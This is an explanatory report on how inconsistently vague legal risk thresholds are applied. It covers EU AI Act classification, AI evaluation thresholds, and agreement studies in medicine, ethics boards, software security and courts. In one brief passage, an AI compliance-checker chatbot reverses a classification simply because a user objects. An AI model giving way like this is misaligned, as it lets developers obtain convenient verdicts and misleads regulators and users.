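Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Legislators set the categories in advance by listing uses in an annex, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that companies still have to judge risk when they classify their own systems.

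Much of that judgement arises under Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

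A tool that converts job applications to a single file format probably qualifies for the exemption, and one that ranks applicants does not. A tool that summarises applications is harder to classify. A recruiter might read 300 summaries and open only 20 full applications. One regulator could treat the summaries as preparatory work, because a person still chooses whom to interview. Another could find that the summaries materially influenced the rejection of the other 280 applicants. If the summaries evaluate the applicants, the tool may also be profiling them, which would rule out the exemption.

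The Commission missed the original deadline of 2 February 2026 for its guidance and published a draft on 19 May. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft, meeting any one of the four conditions is enough for the exemption, unless outputs taken together materially influence a decision. That exception would probably count against the summarising tool, although "materially" still needs interpreting. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

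The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is not binding, and the Commission describes it as a first interpretation, but it could make decisions more consistent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow it, and companies have an obvious reason to do the same. The EU has also postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, which leaves more time to settle the text. The Commission can also change the law itself by amending the four conditions.

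Article 15 sets another vague threshold by requiring high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) identifies four choices needed to apply this phrase: which performance measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. It gives the example of an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always reports no cancer is also 99.8% accurate, even though it misses every patient. Two regulators could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test if one looked at overall accuracy and the other at missed cancers.

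European standards bodies are working on technical standards for accuracy. A company that follows an adopted standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to cover how companies choose and document their accuracy measures, but to let each company decide what error rate is acceptable. Companies might then follow the same procedure but accept very different numbers of missed cancers.

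### What happens when people classify AI systems

In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems under a draft of the Act and could not clearly place a large share of them. Later researchers have used the final text, but they have mostly studied how hard classification is rather than whether different people classify the same system the same way.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 practitioners at one large company an online tool that guided them through the Act's categories. The first 11 each classified a real system from their own work while researchers watched. These participants struggled with terms such as "safety component" and even "AI system". Several misread the questions about prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for. Only half of those who later answered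 a questionnaire felt confident using the tool on their own.

The other 67 used the tool unobserved, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine had trouble with the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. That difficulty comes from the number of laws involved, so clearer definitions of "significant" would not solve it. Schnitzer and colleagues did not have two people classify the same system, so their study cannot show how often practitioners would agree. They also collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines in February 2025.

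Automated tools are not obviously more reliable. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 online tools that assess AI systems against the Act. The researchers ran six scenarios, most of them textbook examples such as a spam filter and a tool for screening job applicants, through eight questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in the reports these produced contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is proper when a tool lacks facts, but many reports did not make clear whether a hedge reflected missing facts or a qualification in the law itself. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A developer who wanted a lighter classification could easily exploit such a tool.

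Sometimes a system is described in too little detail to classify. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), researchers and experts checked a language model's classification of 138 AI uses and agreed with it on 90%. The model called the other 14 low risk, but the experts thought there was too little information to classify them. The 90% figure partly reflects how many uses were clear, and it shows little about agreement between people because the experts were reviewing answers the model had already given.

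*AIReg-Bench* (2025) measured how closely people with legal training agree on a related question, whether a system complies with the Act's high-risk requirements. Six law graduates, law students and lawyers independently rated extracts from technical documentation, with three people rating each extract. Their agreement was 0.786 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that can handle more than two raters. That figure excludes two raters, one harsh and one lenient. With them included, it was about 0.65. The lower figure seems more relevant to enforcement, because a company cannot ask the EU to disregard an unusually strict authority.

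Even after training, the six experts sometimes disagreed completely. For example, the three raters of an extract on risk management for a credit-scoring system gave it scores of 1, 5 and 5. Average disagreement was highest for the articles on data quality and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The second article contains the phrase "appropriate level", which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues criticised.

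*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found a similar pattern when four raters sorted 87 of the Act's high-risk requirements by type. Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Agreement was highest for requirements about documents and lowest where the raters had to decide whether a risk was specific to AI. All four had similar professional backgrounds, which probably made agreement easier. A national authority that employs engineers and one that employs lawyers may well disagree more.

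### A number for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and other products, the Act combines an open-ended phrase with a numerical threshold. If a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it counts as posing systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties. That test alone would be hard to apply consistently, because it does not specify which capabilities matter most and the standard rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model.

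The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation shows how the count works:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies. Training the same model on 8 trillion tokens takes about 0.96 × 10²⁵, so the presumption does not apply.

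Models that the threshold classifies poorly still require judgement. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties unless it can persuade the Commission that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case, and it can designate the model if it judges the capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. This arrangement makes routine cases predictable while still letting regulators act on a small but dangerous model.

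After a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer has more freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, asks developers to define tiers for the main systemic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities but may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

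The Code's requirement that tiers be measurable should rule out a tier defined only as "significant uplift", with no test attached. But the Code does not set the numbers. One developer could place its top tier at a doubling of novices' success rate and another at a fivefold increase, and both tiers would be measurable. The requirement therefore helps more with checking whether a developer has applied its own tier correctly than with comparing tiers across developers.

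### Who keeps 27 countries consistent

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so national authorities cannot reach conflicting decisions about them. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement of the manipulation ban in Article 5 "highly fragmented and decentralized", and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, emphasises in *Prohibited practices* that the article requires a case-by-case assessment.

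Several safeguards limit the divergence. When a case has effects across borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and other countries' authorities. The procedure that follows can end with the Commission deciding whether the practice is prohibited. For purely domestic cases, authorities are supposed to look to the guidelines and cooperate through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The cross-border procedure seems better at correcting an overly strict authority than an overly lenient one. It starts when an authority finds a problem, so if a regulator reviews the companion app and takes no action, other countries may have no decision to challenge.

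Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. It is unclear whether any national authority has yet interpreted "appreciably impairing" or "significant harm" in a decision under Article 5(1)(a). Authorities cannot begin enforcing the rules on the high-risk exemption until the postponed duties take effect in December 2027. A dispute over either provision would have to pass through national proceedings before the Court could rule on it. Until it does, the Commission's non-binding explanations are the main common reference for authorities in all 27 countries.

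## How agreement is measured, and how far expert raters agree

It is too early to count how often national authorities agree on "significant harm". Researchers have measured agreement on similarly vague words elsewhere by giving many people the same cases to judge. Their results should be read carefully, because the most familiar measure of agreement can make raters look far more consistent than they are.

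### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two evaluators each assess the same 100 models for significant uplift, with these results:

| | Second evaluator: yes | Second evaluator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First evaluator: no | 5 | 85 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that get the same answer from both. Here it is 90%. But both evaluators nearly always say no, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the evidence. Each says yes to 10% of models. If they handed out those answers at random, both would say yes to 1% of models and no to 81%:

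chance agreement = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If the evaluators had instead both said yes to 45 models, both said no to 45, and disagreed on the other 10, again with each saying yes to five of those, percentage agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa falls when one answer is rare, because evaluators would then often agree on the common answer by chance.

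Some statisticians regard this as a flaw and have proposed other corrections. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes two in an introduction to the subject. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient assumes that a guessing rater would choose each answer equally often, which gives 0.80 for the table above. Gwet's AC assumes that guessing happens mainly in hard cases and that hard cases are uncommon when nearly all answers are the same, which gives about 0.88. The same set of answers can therefore yield 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88, depending on the assumption about guessing.

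The low figure is more informative for a safety threshold. A yes triggers the duty, and when either evaluator says yes, the other agrees only half the time. The 85 models to which both evaluators answered no raise the percentage, but they don't show that developers of worrying models would be treated alike. Anyone who reports agreement on a threshold should publish the whole table, since the coefficient alone doesn't show how often evaluators agree on yes and how often on no.

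An extreme gap between percentage agreement and kappa appears in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026). Three senior law students assessed a language model's analysis of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each answer, they recorded whether the model had carried out each of four standard steps, such as asking whether the interference with free speech was lawful. They disagreed on 11 of 240 judgements. Pairs of students agreed 97% of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.14.

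Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact, because the model almost never left out a step. That explains the arithmetic, but their published averages also imply that the three students, who agreed very well that steps were present, never unanimously agreed that one was missing. The students recorded a missing step in only 13 of 720 individual ratings. Each of the 11 split judgements accounts for at least one of those ratings, which leaves at most two, too few for a case in which all three students recorded a missing step.

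The same students also rated how thorough each step was on a scale from 1 to 5. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but this was easy because nearly all ratings were 4 or 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used in the study of compliance with the EU AI Act described earlier, was only 0.09. Three language models agreed with each other much better, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. An AI developer that used several copies of a model to judge whether its thresholds had been met could get very consistent verdicts that a human panel would not share.

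### Why disagreement gathers near the line

Agreement also depends on which cases the raters see. Suppose evaluators all accept that uplift means a ratio of success rates, and that everyone has a private cut-off for "significant". The cut-offs follow a bell curve with an average of 2, a doubling, and a standard deviation of 0.5. For any measured uplift, the share of evaluators whose cut-off lies below it gives the chance p that a randomly chosen evaluator says yes. Two of them split when one says yes and the other says no:

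chance of a split = 2 × p × (1 − p)

| Measured uplift | Chance that one evaluator says yes | Chance that two evaluators split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 27% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 4% |

At an uplift of exactly 2, two evaluators would disagree about half the time. At 3, they would disagree less than 5% of the time, even though their private definitions differ just as much. At 2.53, Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4, about a quarter of pairs would disagree.

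A researcher can therefore make the same evaluators look consistent or inconsistent by choosing the cases. If 90 of 100 models have an uplift of 1 or 3 and the other 10 have an uplift of 2, pairs of evaluators would agree on about 91 models, but more than half of the disagreements would come from the 10 models at the threshold. For the same reason, agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare unless the cases were about equally difficult.

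The calculation also assumes that the evaluators accept the same measurement. If they doubt it to different degrees, they will disagree over a wider range of results. In real studies, disagreement can come from the word, the evidence, or the raters, and telling which takes some care.

### What readers think "likely" means

The clearest evidence on how people interpret vague words comes from studies that ask them to translate expressions of probability into numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate science for governments, uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as intended.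 In the study, 223 paid volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the IPCC had in mind, and the lowest and highest values it could have meant.

Among people who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official range, and 32% gave one entirely below it. The figures were only slightly better, at 6% and 27%, among people who could open the official scale with a click at any time. Readers consistently interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so very likely events seemed less likely and very unlikely events more likely.

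Some of this confusion may have come from how the sentences were worded. The researchers rewrote four of them to balance the number of positive and negative terms, which produced some awkward double negatives, such as a claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent. But the main pattern has held up well since. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Readers in every sample placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended.

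*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment, in which 924 members of the public read sentences from American intelligence reports. The official scale for those reports gives each phrase its own range, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely", and the researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with it. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% shares 10 of the 19 points the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw the words alone and 66% for those who also saw the official numbers in brackets. It was 39% for people who had to click to see the numbers. Fewer than half of that group clicked, and those who did averaged 44%.

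Even when the sentence included a numerical range, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. The participants may have been careless, or may have thought the intelligence analysts were wrong and adjusted the figure. Either way, defining the word did not make everyone interpret it the same way. Readers also disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of their estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". This is a problem for AI safety, where the claim at issue is often that a catastrophe is unlikely.

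Medical language has the same problem. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies of the terms doctors use for risk and found that people on average took "rare" to mean 10%. European drug regulators use "rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, so a typical reader may overestimate the risk a hundredfold.

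Participants in these experiments had no data to weigh, so most of the disagreement must have come from the words and the people reading them. Readers who were better with numbers gave interpretations closer to the intelligence scale. Wintle and colleagues note that in Budescu's studies, people's interpretations of the climate sentences varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, but they found no comparable link between best estimates and political orientation in their own study. An evaluator's general attitude to AI risk could plausibly affect how they interpret "significant" in the same way, though neither experiment tested that.

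The results do not transfer directly to professional evaluators, who have time to study a definition and reasons to follow it. But according to Wintle and colleagues, even weather forecasters, who are trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, vary as much as other people when the context changes. Applying "significant uplift" is also harder than interpreting a probability phrase, because probability has an agreed scale from 0 to 100%, whereas uplift may be a ratio, a difference or a saving of time.

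Budescu and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of communication" for people's tendency to assume that everyone else understands a probability word as they do. This illusion could affect how a threshold is drafted as well as how it is applied. A committee might agree unanimously on "significant" when one member means a 10% increase and another means a fivefold increase, and discover the difference only when a model's uplift falls between the two.

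### Ethics boards and "minimal risk"

Research ethics boards use terms of degree, such as "minimal", to decide whether a study may go ahead, which is much closer to what AI evaluators do. American rules let a board approve research on children that offers them no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or a minor increase over minimal. The rules define minimal risk as the risk ordinarily encountered in daily life or in routine examinations, but they do not define a "minor increase".

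*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues) reports a 2002 telephone survey that asked the chairs of 188 boards to classify procedures researchers might perform on healthy 11-year-olds. The table combines the two categories that a board could approve, and the last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen chairs would disagree about whether a procedure falls within them. The percentages do not add up to 100% because some chairs answered "don't know".

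| Procedure | Could be approved | Too risky | Chance that two chairs split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging, no sedation | 83% | 9% | 15% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 73% | 19% | 28% |
| Allergy skin test | 66% | 27% | 36% |
| Electromyography, a test of muscles and nerves | 53% | 41% | 44% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 37% | 59% | 44% |
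| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 15% | 82% | 25% |

Much like the hypothetical evaluators with private cut-offs, the chairs agreed almost completely about taking blood but disagreed nearly half the time about procedures in the middle of the risk range. Someone who had tested them only on blood draws would have concluded that "minimal risk" can be applied consistently.

Shah and colleagues suggest that chairs may have disagreed about allergy tests because nobody had measured how much anxiety the tests cause. But missing evidence about the study's risk cannot explain the disagreement over the drug study, for which the researchers specified a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and no other adverse effects. They estimate that a child faces about the same risk of death in a single car trip across town at rush hour. The chairs had an exact figure and a legal definition based on daily life, and they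 still divided 37% to 59%. Some of them may not have known how dangerous ordinary car travel is. If so, they lacked a fact about the baseline rather than the study, just as an evaluator might know a model's success rate exactly but not what novices can already do without it.

Ratings also depended on the rater. Chairs aged 60 or over had more than five times the odds of chairs under 50 of putting electromyography in a lower risk category, though this estimate is very imprecise. Chairs who relied heavily on the official definition tended to be stricter than those who barely used it. Neither professional background nor experience on ethics boards made a statistically significant difference, so requiring experienced reviewers would not necessarily make ratings more consistent.

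Some chairs in the survey apparently measured risk against the daily life of a sick child, although the consensus was that the standard should refer to typical children. 6% of chairs rated a lumbar puncture without sedation as minimal risk for an ill child who had already had many, compared with 2% for a healthy child. The difference is small, but the same ambiguity about the baseline lets two AI developers measure uplift against different years.

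The survey is a limited guide to real decisions because the chairs answered alone and by telephone. On an actual board, a member who had performed electromyography might have told the others what it involves. Such discussion would probably reduce disagreement about the evidence, but it is less clear that it would bring two separate boards to the same view of a "minor increase".

### Psychiatric diagnosis

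Psychiatrists have measured their agreement for decades, and they work with a similar mix of listed criteria and words of degree. Many diagnoses in DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, require symptoms that cause "clinically significant distress or impairment". Before the manual was published, researchers tested selected diagnoses at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes how two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their ordinary methods, and independently decided whether the patient had a given disorder.

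Seemüller, in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the new manual, and *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, which supplies the last figure, report these kappas:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Binge eating disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 |
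| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |

Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder but 0.48 for the mild form. The mild form lies between normal ageing and dementia, so clinicians have to distinguish it from both. Different patients and centres could account for some of the gap in kappa, but it is what one would expect if raters disagree more about cases near a threshold.

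The phrase "clinically significant" cannot fully explain the low figure for depression, because post-traumatic stress disorder has the same requirement and reached 0.67. The trials did not test the phrase separately from the rest of the criteria. The evidence could also differ between interviews, which took place four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. A patient might have felt better by the second interview or described the same weeks differently. AI evaluators who read the same test results don't have that problem, so they might agree more closely than these clinicians did, at least when their criteria are similarly clear.

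The psychiatrists then disagreed about how much agreement is enough. Researchers involved in the new trials had suggested in advance that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be "acceptable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter whose signatories included people who had run the trials for the third edition, DSM-III, objected that this standard was too low. The DSM-III researchers had counted only kappas above 0.7 as good, and their own trial, which had a similar design, had reached 0.66 overall for the main group of disorders. They took this as proof that ordinary clinicians could reach at least 0.6.

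The kappa of 0.28 for depression has received different labels, though nobody misread the number. It was "acceptable" on the scale proposed beforehand and would be "fair" on a common scale from 1977. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* repeats the description "questionable", and Seemüller found it "very disappointing". A regulator that required "good agreement" among evaluators would therefore be adding another qualitative threshold.

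### Scoring the severity of software flaws

One response to vague words is to break a judgement into smaller questions and combine the answers with a formula. Computer security does this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether the victim has to do something first. A formula turns the answers into a score, and fixed bands determine its label. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "High", for example, and higher scores are "Critical".

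In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score flaws from written descriptions using CVSS version 3.1. Each person scored four of eight flaws, and the researchers concentrated on three of the eight scoring questions. They took the correct answers from the official CVSS examples where possible.

| Question and flaw | How the analysts answered |
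|---|---|
| Is an attack through Google Chrome over the network, or local? | About 70% network, 30% local |
| Is an attack through an infected PDF over the network, or local? | About 40% network, 60% local |
| Does a malicious link require action by the user? | 76% yes |
| Does malicious code stored on a website require action by the user? | 58% yes |
| Does the attack affect anything beyond the vulnerable component? | About 40% yes for all five flaws tested |

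For the last question, agreement was barely better than chance. One analyst wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses".

None of these questions contains a word of degree. The analysts who disagreed about code stored on a website understood the attack, but only some counted visiting the page as an action by the user. Their disagreement came from ambiguity rather than vagueness, and the official examples resolve it by counting the visit as a user action. The choice still affects the severity label. If such an attack is otherwise easy and does limited damage beyond the vulnerable component, the formula gives 6.1 ("Medium") if the attack requires user action and 7.2 ("High") if it does not.

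Nine months later, 59 of the analysts rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two they had not seen before. Of these analysts, 68% changed the severity label of at least one original flaw. The rate for any single flaw was lower, between 34% and 56%, because each analyst had two chances to change. Literature on probability words is divided on whether individuals are this inconsistent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews in which each person used a word consistently but differed from other people, along with other studies that dispute that individuals are consistent. The CVSS result suggests that at least some of the apparent disagreement between evaluators comes from individual evaluators changing their judgments over time.

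Wunder and colleagues attribute the inconsistency more to the system than to its users. Years of experience with CVSS did not predict better answers, and all the personal factors they examined together explained only about 12% of the variation. Consulting the official documents while scoring helped, as did knowing what they contain. But guidance on the hard cases is spread over three documents, and about 30% of the analysts had never read any of them. Most readers never opened the intelligence scale either, and even a well-written definition of "significant uplift" could go unread in the same way.

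The formula also did not prevent people from working backwards from the score they wanted. One analyst thought a minor weakness deserved a "Low" score and admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to one question to get it. In the written record, the answers would look like a sequence of technical findings. An AI developer scoring a model on several dimensions could also work backwards, perhaps without noticing.

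CVSS is probably less inconsistent overall than the study suggests, because the researchers chose questions that experienced users had already identified as troublesome. The analysts also worked alone, whereas an assessment at work usually involves about ten people. However, the analysts scored common types of flaw, which most of them handle regularly, while evaluators of frontier models have far fewer cases to practise on.

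### From single raters to panels

Most of these studies measured agreement between individuals, but a panel usually decides whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. In the earlier example with private cut-offs, suppose that each panel draws its members at random from the same pool, and that they vote independently and the majority decides. At an uplift of 2.5, two single evaluators disagree 27% of the time, two panels of three about 13% of the time, and two panels of five about 6% of the time. At an uplift of exactly 2, two panels of any odd size disagree half the time, because the pool is evenly divided and each panel is equally likely to vote either way.

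A company's evaluators share training, colleagues and earlier decisions, so they are likely to use more similar cut-offs than raters drawn at random from a single pool. If cut-offs average 1.8 at one company and 2.3 at another, their panels will probably disagree about a model with an uplift of 2, with only the first calling it significant. Larger panels would make this disagreement more likely, because each panel's average cut-off would tend to be closer to its company's average. A high kappa within one company is therefore not evidence of agreement between companies.

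Panels that decide on frontier models also have advantages over the people in these studies. They can spend weeks on an important case, while the median CVSS assessment takes five minutes, and they can ask for another experiment when the evidence is unclear. This should reduce disagreement caused by haste or missing facts, but it would have done little to help the ethics chairs agree, since they knew the exact risk of death and still disagreed about whether it was a minor increase.

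It would also take a long time to measure how well such panels agree. The DSM-5 trials were designed to estimate kappa with a standard error below 0.1. By a standard approximation, that precision would require about 280 cases for the two evaluators at the start, with 90% agreement and a yes rate of 10%. If twelve developers each released two models a year, and two independent panels judged every one, collecting 280 cases would take more than eleven years.

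## How consistently judges apply words such as substantial and significant

Judges are trained to interpret vague words, can consult colleagues, and make decisions that affect real people. Researchers have tested their consistency in two ways. In identical-case experiments, many judges decide the same file, so any difference in outcome comes from the judges. Other researchers compare real decisions in courts that assign cases at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should receive a similar mix, so a large gap between two judges' average outcomes is unlikely to be due to the cases.

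### Fifty judges and the same files

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes the best-known experiment in which judges sentenced the same defendants. Fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received five real reports a week on convicted defendants, with names and other identifying details changed, and wrote down the sentence they would impose in each case. Twenty of the reports represented the courts' ordinary cases.

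In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Ignoring the extremes narrows the range only modestly, since at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six chose 5 years or less. Sentences for a bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. For a counterfeiter, more than half of 48 judges would have chosen probation and at least 12 would have chosen prison, so two judges picked at random would have disagreed roughly 40% to 50% of the time.

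Congress had set maximum sentences and left almost everything else to these judges, so the experiment shows how far judges diverge with very little legal guidance, not how consistently they interpret a vague threshold. The sentences also had no consequences, and judges may take more care with a real defendant. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the disagreement, but not by much, because experienced judges sentencing familiar crimes diverged about as widely as the whole group.

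Almost all the judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, and the researchers found no pattern that explained this. Experience did not bring judges closer to agreement. In ten further cases, half the judges received one version of a report and half received a version with a single feature changed, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. Judges disagreed about how some of these features should count, but this had no noticeable effect on the overall spread, so resolving the disagreements one at a time would have done little to narrow it. This suggests that settling the parts of "significant uplift" separately may do little to make AI evaluators agree.

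Other researchers have asked judges to express "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials, as a probability. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein published the answers he received from judges in his New York district. Those who gave a figure ranged from 76% to 95%. A larger survey of federal judges, which the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, produced an average of about 90%. A judge who is 85% sure that a defendant is guilty would convict under a 76% cut-off but acquit under a 95% one. In the closest cases, the lower cut-off allows a 24% chance of convicting an innocent person, compared with 5% for the higher one. However, the surveys show only what judges say the phrase means, and judges seldom reason with explicit probabilities in a trial.

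### Asylum decisions and random assignment

Asylum applicants in the United States must show a "well-founded fear" of persecution. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the Supreme Court indicated that a 10% chance of persecution could be enough. This is more numerical guidance than most vague words get, but it has not made asylum decisions consistent.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed records that included 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The courts assign nearly all cases to even out workloads, without regard to their merits. The pattern was similar among asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a judge. One officer refused all 273 Chinese applicants, in a region where officers granted 15% of such claims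 on average. If each application had a 15% chance of success, the probability of 273 refusals in a row would be less than one in a billion billion.

Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence, because cases are randomly assigned only within each court. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues know of no reason why Orlando should attract far more genuine refugees, but it remains possible.

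Some offices were more consistent. In one region, no officer's grant rate for Ethiopians differed from the regional average by more than 50% of that average. This is partly because the average was high. It was 72%, so an officer could deviate only by granting fewer than 36% of claims, since deviating upwards would require a rate above 108%. For Chinese applicants in the other region, the average was 15%, so any officer below 7.5% or above 22.5% counted as deviating.

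Much of the disagreement is probably about facts rather than the meaning of "well-founded". An applicant's own testimony is often the main evidence, so the decision can depend on whether a judge believes it. In a third region, individual officers' grant rates for Indian claims ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution took place in India, or how many applicants were lying. Defining "well-founded" would not settle either question. CGRS's *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017), a note by a centre that campaigns for refugees, reported that the disparities persisted a decade later.

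### What sentencing guidelines changed

Congress responded to sentencing disparity by replacing most of the judges' discretion with a grid. From November 1987, federal judges had to score the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record, then find the box where the two scores met. Each of the 258 boxes gave a range of sentences, with the longest only about 25% above the shortest. Judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

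In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. In 2007, *Gall* required appeal courts to defer more to trial judges, and *Kimbrough* allowed trial judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the underlying policy.

Several studies have used the random assignment of cases to measure how much sentences depend on the judge. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated the gap in average sentence between two typical judges in the same courthouse. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) studied how much of the variation in sentences depended on the judge. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang,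 2013) used data on more than 600,000 defendants to estimate how much longer they spent in prison if they were assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average.

| Study and measure | Before the guidelines | Binding guidelines | Advisory guidelines, after the 2007 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: gap between two typical judges | 17% (4.9 months) | 11% (3.9 months) | Not studied |
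| Hofer and colleagues: share of variation due to the judge | 2.32% | 1.24% | Not studied |
| Yang: extra time from a harsher judge | Not studied | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |

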